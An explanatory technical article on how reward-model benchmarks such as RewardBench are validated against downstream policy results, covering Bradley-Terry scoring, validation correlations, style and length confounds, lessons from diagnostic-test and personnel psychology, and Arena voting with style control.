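# Downstream evaluations as imperfect ground truth for validating reward models

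## How reward benchmarks are checked against trained models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how good the answer is. AI developers need one because people can compare thousands of answers by hand, but not the millions a language model produces during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a limited set of answers, the developer fits a reward model to those comparisons, and the reward model then scores the language model's answers in place of people during training. Researchers call this language model the *policy*.

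Reward benchmarks are test sets that rank reward models so that developers can choose one before a training run. The ranking is useful only if the reward models near the top also produce better policies. Checking this means using the reward models and measuring the resulting policies. These measurements have their own errors, some of which reward models and their benchmarks share.

### Training a reward model

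The training data consist of triples: a prompt, the answer that people chose and the answer that they rejected. To connect these choices with scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that people prefer the first is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

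Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, write the training loss for one pair as

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

which is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice people actually made. Training pushes the average of this loss down, and so pushes chosen answers above rejected ones.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran an open reward model on three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the physics thought experiment. The correct one, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. With the first two scores, the formula gives a probability of 0.5025 that people prefer the correct answer, which is almost even odds. Against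 the longer wrong answer the probability is 0.455, so this reward model slightly favours the mistake. The loss on that last pair is 0.79, compared with 0.69 if the two answers had scored equally and 0.13 if the correct answer had scored two points higher.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A score of 4.48 therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

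### Pairwise accuracy and the origin of RewardBench

A reward benchmark usually contains the same kind of triples as the training data, with a label for the better answer that its makers trust. The reward model scores both answers, and the pair counts as a win if the better one scores higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of wins:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,r(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) > r(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})\,\right]$$

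Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The size of the score gap does not matter. In the Schrödinger example, the reward model gets full credit for the first pair, where it scores the better answer 0.01 higher, and none for the second. Some benchmarks use a different format. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly compares one good answer with three bad ones, which lowers the random baseline to 25%.

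In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, turned this count into a public leaderboard called RewardBench. Until then developers had mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets, where, according to Lambert and colleagues, disagreement among the human annotators limited accuracy to 60 to 70%. RewardBench had 2,985 new or repurposed triples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, covering ordinary chat, chat with deliberately misleading answers, safety and reasoning. In the code triples, for instance, the rejected answer contains a bug. The older datasets formed a fifth section, which counted half as much as each of the others in the overall score.

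The launch post for Ai2's *RewardBench* left for future work the correlation between a reward model's score and the performance of policies trained with it. In the paper, Lambert and colleagues called this correlation "a crucial next step" and wrote that first experiments were underway. Lambert's course material, in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, has since described accuracy on benchmarks like RewardBench as "a proxy for a proxy". Developers train a reward model to predict preferences, but their goal is a better policy.

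### Three ways to use a reward model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This method is popular for testing reward models because it doesn't update the policy's weights and so takes less compute than training. Papers in this area typically use values of n between 5 and 16.

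Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers, changing its weights to make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The pairs usually come already labelled, with no separate reward model involved. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used DPO to test reward models by having each one label the pairs. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one, with the same draw for every reward model. They then trained a separate policy on each reward model's pairs. Because all the answers were generated before training, the reward models never scored anything the policy wrote as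 it changed.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy in repeated rounds. In each round, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Of the three tests, PPO is the one in which a flaw in the reward model does the most damage, because any kind of answer that the reward model overrates can become more common with each round.

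In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before picking the better of two answers. The two had nearly equal accuracy on three reward benchmarks, with 74.7, 88.5 and 65.1% for RRM-32B and 74.1, 87.9 and 65.2% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues then used each to train the same starting policy by reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The experiment covers only two reward models, but it shows that similar benchmark accuracy does not guarantee similarly good policies.

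### The validation procedure

Results like this are why makers of reward benchmarks now tend to publish a check against policies. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, give the clearest formal statement of it. In outline:

1. Choose a set of reward models. Liu and colleagues used four and Frick and colleagues nine, with cost as the stated reason for stopping there. Malik and colleagues managed 113 with best-of-16, but only 17 with PPO.
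2. Score every reward model on the benchmark. This gives the first column of numbers.
3. Use each reward model on the same starting policy, so that there is one new policy, or one set of selected answers, per reward model. Everything else has to stay fixed. In *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, the four training runs shared their prompts, starting weights, optimiser settings and generation budget.
4. Apply an outcome measure, meaning some evaluation of the resulting answers. This gives the second column.
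5. Correlate the two columns. Some researchers correlate the raw scores (Pearson's coefficient), while others, like Zhou and colleagues, first turn both columns into rankings (Spearman's). The result is the validation correlation, and it runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose there are four reward models, A to D, and we measure the outcome by the percentage of prompts on which the new policy's answer beats the old policy's. The numbers are invented.

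| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Rank | Win rate of its policy | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 52 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 85 | 2 | 58 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 3 | 50 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 4 | 41 | 4 | 0 |

Spearman's coefficient is $1 - 6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference in rank and $n$ the number of reward models. Here it is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$, and Pearson's coefficient on the raw scores is 0.82. Despite these high correlations, a developer using the benchmark would have picked A when B gave the better policy. The Spearman result is also weak evidence because there are only four models. Four of their 24 possible orders agree with the benchmark's order at least this well, so a benchmark that ranked the models at random would reach 0.8 or higher one time in six.

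Published validations have the same weakness in milder forms. Liu and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench, with a p-value of 0.07, against 0.21 for RewardBench. That p-value is too low for a correlation of 0.55 across only four reward models. It fits twelve data points, which four reward models would supply if each were tested on maths, code and safety, but points that share a reward model are not independent.

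The results also depend on which reward models are compared. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reports correlations above 0.8 for every dimension of preference tested, using PPO and ten reward models. But those ten came from two base models and five training set sizes, from 50,000 to 400,000 examples. A benchmark will do well on such a set if it can distinguish reward models trained on little data from those trained on a lot, and it may still not help in choosing between strong candidates.

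The choice of statistic can also change how well a benchmark appears to agree with trained models. For best-of-n, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) scores 0.92 on NDCG, a measure of ranking agreement that gives most weight to the top places, but has a Spearman correlation of 0.26 on the same data. A rival benchmark with a Spearman correlation of 0.09 scores 0.66 on NDCG, so the Spearman correlations are probably more informative.

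### The second column

Everything above takes the outcome measure for granted. In practice it comes from one of three families.

Human votes are the most direct downstream evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into a score for each model. However, voters may respond to presentation as well as substance.

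AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard replace human voters with a strong language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Using an LLM judge is far cheaper, but the results also depend on the judge's own preferences.

Checkable tasks are problems whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, such as maths questions with a known solution or coding problems with unit tests. The marking doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but most of what people ask a chatbot can't be marked this way.

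Researchers then treat whichever downstream score they have as the truth. Frick and colleagues write of viewing downstream performance "as ground truth", and some such assumption is hard to avoid when ranking benchmarks. But the developer wants to improve the quality of the policy's answers in use (the target quality), which no available measure captures exactly. Vote counts and pass rates are imperfect measures of it too, with their own noise and biases.

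The developers of *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in counselling dialogues, validated it with best-of-16 answers ranked by BERTScore, which measures a text's similarity to a reference text. They concede that BERTScore is a "surface-level metric" that does not fully capture whether an answer is therapeutically appropriate, but argue that it is good enough for comparing rankings. They may be right, but a correlation with BERTScore cannot establish that.

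The toy example has the same problem. Suppose the researchers had given the four policies a maths test instead, and A to D had solved 61%, 55%, 63% and 60% of the problems. The outcome ranks become 2, 4, 1 and 3, the squared differences add up to 10, and the validation correlation falls from 0.8 to 0, even though the reward models, policies and benchmark scores are unchanged. To judge whether the benchmark is valid, researchers now have to decide which outcome measure is closer to the target quality, and whether the win rate and the benchmark agreed only because both reward something else, such as longer answers.

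## What agreement with an imperfect measure can and cannot show

When a benchmark and a win rate agree, the cause is usually a mix of quality and a shared preference for something like length. Simple algebra shows how the two contributions add up.

### Splitting a validation correlation in two

Each reward model in a validation study supplies one benchmark score, $X$, and one outcome score, $Y$. Let $q$ be the target quality of the policy that the reward model produces, and $s$ how far the reward model pushes answers towards some style, such as greater length. Put all four in standard units, so that across reward models each has mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose for now that $q$ and $s$ are uncorrelated. Then write

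$$X = a_q\,q + a_s\,s + e_X \qquad\qquad Y = b_q\,q + b_s\,s + e_Y$$

where $e_X$ and $e_Y$ are noise, unrelated to each other and to everything else. Statisticians call the weights *loadings*. With these assumptions a loading is also a correlation, so $a_q$ is the correlation between the benchmark and target quality. That is the number a developer would like to have.

The correlation between two variables in standard units is the average of their product. Multiplying out $XY$ gives nine terms, and seven of them average to zero because they pair things that are unrelated. What remains is

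$$\text{corr}(X,Y) = a_q b_q + a_s b_s$$

The style factor enters the total in the same way as quality, and the total does not show how much came from each. In the invented example below, the outcome measure loads 0.5 on quality and 0.7 on style.

| Benchmark | Loading on quality | Loading on style | Part from quality | Part from style | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
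| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Style only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

B tracks quality better than A, but A has a much higher validation correlation. Even a perfect benchmark would reach only 0.50 here, less than a benchmark that measured only style.

An outcome measure with a 0.7 loading on style is a bad one, but a much smaller loading is enough to put A ahead of B. A gains $0.6\,b_s$ from style and B gains an extra $0.2\,b_q$ from quality, so A comes out ahead whenever $b_s$ is more than a third of $b_q$. If $b_q$ is 0.5, that happens at any style loading above about 0.17. At 0.17, style accounts for under 3% of the variance in the outcome measure, compared with 25% for quality.

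A benchmark can correlate less with a downstream outcome because it penalises a confound that the outcome rewards, such as style. Some of the wrong answers in RM-Bench are longer than the right ones, so a reward model that favours length loses points there. If such a benchmark loaded 0.8 on quality and −0.3 on style, and the outcome loaded 0.5 on quality and 0.7 on style, their correlation would be 0.40 − 0.21 = 0.19.

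Testing more reward models reduces sampling error but does not fix these problems. With 17 reward models, the number that Malik and colleagues tested with PPO, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.74. With the 113 they tested with best-of-16 sampling, the interval narrows to between 0.23 and 0.54. But the estimate of A's correlation would only get closer to 0.72, which is the wrong number if the question is how well A tracks quality.

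This result depends heavily on the assumption that quality and style are unrelated, which may well be false. Reward models that favour longer answers may also tend to produce better policies. If $q$ and $s$ correlate at 0.3 and the loadings stay the same, A's correlation with quality rises to 0.78, almost level with B's 0.80, and preferring A is hardly a mistake. A defender of A can therefore reply that style is a fair sign of quality. But that reply depends on the 0.3 correlation, which describes only the reward models in the study. Once developers start choosing or training reward models to score well on A, they can raise the score through style alone, and the correlation may no longer hold.

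### Common methods and contaminated criteria

Psychologists were using essentially the same formula in the 1980s. Suppose a researcher measures two attitudes with one questionnaire. Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, so they score high on both attitudes, and the two correlate even if they have nothing to do with each other. *Common-method variance* is the name for this: variance that comes from the way of measuring and not from the thing measured. Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003), in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, take the following version from the psychologists Cote and Buckley:

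$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{traits}}\sqrt{t_x t_y} + r_{\text{methods}}\sqrt{m_x m_y}$$

Here $t$ and $m$ are the shares of each measure's variance that come from the trait and from the method. The square root of a share is a loading, so the only new term is $r_{\text{methods}}$, which allows for partial similarity between the two methods, as when a benchmark favours length and an outcome measure favours bullet points.

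Cote and Buckley also estimated the sizes of these terms from 70 studies. In attitude measures, about 30% of the variance came from the attitude and 41% from the method, and the methods correlated at 0.556. With these values, the formula gives a correlation of only 0.52 for two perfectly correlated attitudes and 0.23 for two unrelated ones, so method effects can push a correlation down as well as up. Podsakoff and colleagues report that, in studies that measured the same relationships with and without a shared method, one variable explained about 35% of the variance in the other with the shared method and 11% without it, or correlations of roughly 0.59 and 0.33. These figures come from questionnaires and ratings by people, and there is no reason to expect the same sizes in reward benchmarks, but they are a reason to take the style term seriously.

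Personnel psychologists validate a hiring test by correlating its scores with a *criterion*, such as a supervisor's rating of job performance. Brogden and Taylor's *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950) criticizes psychologists for insisting on validating every test while giving the construction of criteria "little attention and less effort". The textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* distinguishes the ultimate criterion, which is everything the employer cares about, from the actual criterion, which is what somebody measured. For reward models, the ultimate criterion is the target quality and the actual criterion is the outcome measure.

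*Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists four biases adapted from Brogden and Taylor. A criterion is *contaminated* if it includes something irrelevant and *deficient* if it leaves out something relevant. The other two biases are unequal units on the criterion's scale and wrong weights in combining its parts. Unequal units matter least here, because they leave a Spearman correlation unchanged.

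In the two-factor model, contamination is the outcome's loading on style. It does the most harm when the benchmark also loads on style, because otherwise the style term is zero and the contamination acts like extra noise. SIOP's example is a supervisor who rates an employee's decision-making after learning that the employee got a top score on a reasoning test. The score influenced the rating, so the two would correlate even if the test predicted nothing.

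Deficiency can raise a correlation as well as weaken it, because a benchmark and an outcome measure can leave out the same thing. Suppose target quality is made up equally of maths ability and writing ability, the two are uncorrelated, and the outcome is a maths test with a loading of 0.9 on maths. A benchmark that also loads 0.9 on maths and zero on writing correlates 0.81 with the outcome and 0.64 with target quality. A benchmark that loads 0.9 on target quality as a whole correlates only 0.57 with the outcome. The shared gap reverses the order of the benchmarks, as the shared style preference did, even though neither measure rewards anything bad.

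### Agreement between single verdicts

Researchers also measure agreement on individual verdicts by counting how often a reward model and an LLM judge pick the same answer from a pair. The best analysis of this case comes from medicine. Ideally, medical researchers would compare a new diagnostic test with a *gold standard*, a reference test that never errs. But even biopsies and autopsies can be wrong, so they usually compare the new test with the best imperfect test available.

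Suppose an LLM judge picks the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs. One reward model is right on 70 pairs, and its 30 errors include all 20 of the judge's. Another is right on 90 pairs, and its errors are independent of the judge's. Each pair has only two answers, so when a reward model and the judge are both wrong, they have picked the same answer and count as agreeing. The first model therefore agrees with the judge on 90 pairs and the second on about 74, although the second is more accurate.

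| Reward model | Both right | Both wrong | Only reward model right | Only judge right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, shares the judge's errors | 70 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 90% right, independent errors | 72 | 2 | 18 | 8 | 74% |
| Always right | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| 50% right, shares the judge's errors | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 70% |

The much worse reward model agrees with the judge far more often. The better one disagrees with the judge on 26 pairs and is right on 18 of them, but all 18 are counted as errors. The reward model in the last row picks the good answer no more often than chance, yet its agreement with the judge comes within four points of the 90% reward model's. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, found something similar in simulations, where a classifier that performed at chance got a fairly high score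 against an imperfect reference.

The general formula needs one extra quantity. If the reward model is right with probability $a$ and the judge with probability $b$, let $c$ be the covariance between their being right, meaning how much more often both are right than independence would predict. Then

$$\text{agreement} = ab + (1-a)(1-b) + 2c$$

The covariance counts twice because it adds the same amount to the probability that both measures are right and the probability that both are wrong. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, state this decomposition for medical tests and credit it to Vacek (1985). They also show that the covariance can be at most the smaller of the two accuracies minus their product. For accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8, that maximum is 0.7 − 0.56 = 0.14, and the agreement is 0.56 + 0.06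 + 0.28 = 0.90.

The effects of independent and of shared errors are easier to see in a formula from Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*. It concerns sensitivity, the probability that a test comes out positive for someone who has the disease. Specificity is the probability that it comes out negative for someone who does not. When researchers use an imperfect reference test,

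$$\text{apparent} - \text{true sensitivity} = -\frac{(1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)\,J}{P(R^+)} + \frac{\pi c_1 + (1-\pi)c_0}{P(R^+)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people who have the disease, $Sp_R$ the specificity of the reference, $P(R^+)$ the share of people the reference marks positive, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ the covariances between the two tests among people with and without the disease. $J$ is the new test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, so it is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

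This applies to pairs of answers if "the first answer is better" takes the place of the disease and is true for half the pairs. The 90% accurate reward model has $J = 0.8$, loses 0.16, and appears 74% accurate. The 70% accurate one has $J = 0.4$ and loses only 0.08, but the covariance term adds 0.28, so it appears 90% accurate.

The loss grows with $J$, so an imperfect reference understates a good test more than a poor one. Independent errors don't change the order as long as the judge does better than chance. Without any covariance, the two reward models would agree with the judge 62% and 74% of the time, so a true gap of 20 points would shrink to 12 but keep its sign. Likewise, in the factor model, if style plays no part in the benchmarks or in the outcome, each validation correlation is $a_q$ times the same constant, so the benchmarks come out in the right order. A low validation correlation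 is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is bad. Noise aside, benchmarks are ranked correctly when their errors are unrelated to the outcome's, but shared errors can put the worse one ahead.

Medicine has many examples of an imperfect reference making a test look less accurate than it is. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, a study of five tests for campylobacter infection in 623 patient samples, found that using bacterial culture as the reference understated the sensitivity and specificity of every new test. Culture misses some infections, so researchers count some correct positives as false alarms.

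*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) includes a constructed case in which 20% of patients have typhoid, the new test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and one candidate reference has 85% for both. Among 1,000 patients, that reference flags 170 who have typhoid and 120 who don't. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test flags 148 of these 290, so its sensitivity looks like 51%, well below the true 80%. If their positives overlap as much as their accuracies allow, it flags 240 of the 290 and its sensitivity looks like 83%, slightly above the true figure.

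### How much overlap it takes

A reward model that makes all of the judge's errors is an extreme case. Errors usually overlap for more ordinary reasons. Dendukuri and Joseph give the example of stool examinations for parasites, which detect severe infections more easily because there are more parasites to see. Another test that works better on severe cases will tend to miss the same mild ones. In the campylobacter study, the best-fitting model allowed dependence among the three tests that rely on antibodies.

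Length could play the role of severity for reward models. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in half the pairs. The judge is right on 95% of those pairs and 65% of the rest, or 80% on average. The reward model is right on 90% and 50%, or 70% on average, and apart from length the errors are independent. The covariance of their errors is the product of the two gaps divided by four, or 0.30 × 0.40 / 4 = 0.03. This raises agreement from 62%, the figure for fully independent errors, to 68%, which is still below the better reward model's 74%. To reach 74%, both would need a much stronger length bias, for example with the judge right on 100% and 60% of the two kinds of pair and the reward model right on 100% and 40%.

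This fits the simulations in *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016), where an unmeasured variable affected the accuracy of two imperfect tests. Ignoring the resulting dependence generally caused little bias, even when the variable had a moderate effect. Shared errors grow with the product of the two biases, so they stay small when both biases are modest.

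That is some reassurance when a benchmark has to separate good reward models from bad ones, but much less when the candidates are close. With the same 80% judge and independent errors, reward models that are right 80% and 78% of the time would agree with the judge 68.0% and 66.8% of the time, respectively. If the weaker model's errors had a covariance of 0.01 with the judge's, a third of what length produced above, its agreement would rise to 68.8%, above the stronger model's. Developers who consult a leaderboard are often choosing between candidates about this close.

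### What the agreement figures can settle

If the errors are independent and the judge's accuracy is known, the true accuracy of a reward model follows from its agreement. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compare two medical corrections of this kind. In the two-answer case the calculation is

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{agreement} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{2b-1}$$

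For 74% agreement with an 80% judge this gives 0.5 + 0.24/0.6 = 0.90, which is correct. For 90% agreement it gives 1.17, which is impossible for an accuracy, so the errors cannot be independent. A reward model with independent errors cannot agree with a judge more often than the judge is right, and agreement above that ceiling means the two share errors. For a validation correlation, the equivalent ceiling is the outcome's loading on quality, which was 0.5 in the first table, so A's 0.72 could not have come from quality alone. In practice the ceiling is rarely known, because finding it takes a sample of cases with trustworthy answers.

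Without such a sample, more data of the same kind won't help. Dendukuri and Joseph analysed two tests for a parasitic worm, *Strongyloides*, in 162 Cambodian refugees to Canada. A stool examination was positive for 40 of them and a blood test for 125. The results fit equally well if the stool examination never errs and about 25% were infected, if the blood test never errs and 77% were, or under infinitely many explanations in between. Only outside knowledge about the tests can favour one explanation over another, however many patients are tested.

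When a new diagnostic test agrees poorly with an imperfect reference, the new test may be worse than the reference or better. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 guidance for test makers states that there is "no statistical solution" for deciding which. It asks makers in this position to report the figure as "percent agreement", not as sensitivity or specificity. The same caution would suit a reward benchmark's correlation with AlpacaEval.

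If a careful expert rechecks only the pairs on which the judge and the reward model disagree, the result can show which is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is. For the 70% reward model in the table, the expert would examine ten pairs, find the judge right on all ten, and correctly conclude that the judge is more accurate. But the expert would never see the 20 pairs on which both are wrong. The FDA therefore advises against estimating a test's accuracy this way, and says that researchers must also recheck at least some of the cases where the two tests agree.

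SIOP recommends using several criteria instead of one, which helps when their errors are independent. If three outcome measures are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If two of the three share all their errors, they always determine the majority, which is then right only 80% of the time. Measured against that majority, those two appear 100% accurate, while the third, which is equally accurate, appears 68% accurate. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found the same pattern in a more sophisticated method, which estimates the accuracy of several observers from their verdicts alone. When some observers made dependent errors, the method underestimated their error rates and overestimated those of the independent observers.

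Psychologists have long lacked a universally accepted measure of traits such as anxiety against which to check a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that validation then has to rest on a network of predictions about how the test should behave. Researchers can check such predictions with partial correlation and the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which compares several traits that are each measured in several ways. For a reward benchmark, one prediction would be that its correlation with the outcome remains when length is held constant.

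## Arena votes as the outcome

Frick and colleagues used Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, to validate their reward benchmark. In 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Its operators have tried since 2024 to hold length constant in their scores, so its votes are useful for seeing how large the style term can get in practice.

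### From votes to scores

A visitor can choose one of the two anonymous answers, or vote for a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking.

In Arena's Bradley-Terry fit, each model has a single number for all its answers. On the 400-point scale used for chess ratings, the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

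$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(S_A-S_B)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead therefore means A wins 64% of the time, and a 17-point lead means 52.4%. As with reward model scores, only the gaps matter, so someone has to fix one model's score to determine the rest. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* sets Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, to 1114 and scores the others relative to it.

The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that one rating per model is enough to predict results, which fails if A is better than C at code but worse at poetry and the mix of prompts changes.

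Votes are noisy too. For a model facing opponents of similar strength, the standard error of its score is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, sets a minimum of 1,000 votes for listing a model, which gives a standard error of 11 points and a 95% margin of about ±22. Two policies 17 points apart would need roughly 3,200 votes each before the gap exceeded its margin of error. For the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested with PPO, that would total about 54,000 votes.

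### What else wins a vote

Length has the largest measured effect. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, runs a rival leaderboard on which people compare answers during their own chats. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that an answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other wins 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer wins 67%. These raw rates overstate the effect of length if better models also write more.

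*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbot answers outside Arena, avoids part of this problem by holding the prompt, the model and the answer's position constant. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings and −2.14 for refusals or disclaimers. When participants compared two answers from the same model, the estimate for length fell to 1.84 points but was still clearly positive (standard error 0.16). The researchers had also surveyed participants about what they valued in an answer but had not asked about length.

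The effect of formatting is harder to isolate because longer answers tend to have more of it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from Compar:IA, a French site similar to Arena. The estimates for formatting shrank once the model included length, though bold text was still associated with winning. Adding length to a model that already included formatting raised the share of votes classified correctly only from 63.5% to 63.7%, so the two provide much the same information about votes.

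Tone also matters. In 2025 Arena had a language model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which is what a 100-point lead would produce, and beat negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking a chatbot to "roast" them and liking it when the chatbot plays along. The comparison does not hold the models constant, so very positive answers may win partly because they come from better models.

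Voters rarely have to check facts, and many probably don't. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave annotators answers with deliberate flaws and found that they rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The reward model that preferred a long wrong explanation of Schrödinger's cat made the same kind of error. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so competes with public voting, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate that coin tosses would give if every vote picked a side. One winning answer had invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The review is much weaker evidence about rankings than about single votes, because rankings average over thousands of votes.

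The voters are also self-selected, and they choose the questions. LMArena classified 26% of its prompts from mid-2025 as coding and 7% as maths. Coding made up 12% on Scale AI's site, where 89% of users have a college degree and the median age is 31. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) adds that Arena's users lean towards developers and that the site caps prompts at 12,000 characters. It cites a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. In personnel psychology's terms, these votes are deficient as well as contaminated, so a company building an assistant for long legal documents could learn little from them even if every voter were careful.

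### Style control

In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, described a way to take measurable style out of the scores. They started from two puzzles, namely why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Their method adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

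Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\beta$ is a model's strength before conversion to the 400-point scale, and each $z$ measures how the two answers differ in one respect: length, headers, bold elements and lists. The regression estimates the weights $\gamma$ together with the strengths. For length the difference is

$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. The division makes the gap proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

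As an invented example, suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and writes answers twice as long, so that $z_{\text{length}}$ is 0.33, and the regression gives length a weight of 0.6. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.405, or a 70-point lead. Length accounts for 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20 of the log-odds. The remaining 0.205 corresponds to the 36-point lead that the style-controlled leaderboard would show, and to a predicted win rate of 55% if both models wrote answers of equal length.

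The regression estimates the length weight $\gamma$ largely from how the length gap between the same two models varies across prompts. If A's answers are longer exactly where the extra text helps, $\gamma$ includes some of the value of that text, and the controlled score understates A. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, citing step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. Their analysis is observational, and they proposed randomized trials to settle the matter.

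Controlling for style changed the ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and the Llama model rose to third. Length was the dominant style factor, and headers, bold text and lists had much smaller effects.

Scale AI uses almost the same method and publishes the effect of each control separately. It also controls for loading time, because its users preferred answers that took longer to arrive.

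| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Length, Markdown and loading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

These ranks are among 13 models as of September 2025, with ties. o3 often left out Markdown, the notation for headers, bold text and lists, so it gains four places when the regression controls for Markdown. Loading time is the most doubtful of the three controls. Controlling for it alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. Scale AI suspects that voters take a wait as a sign of careful thought. But a model that thinks longer may also give better answers, in which case the control removes quality along with the bias.

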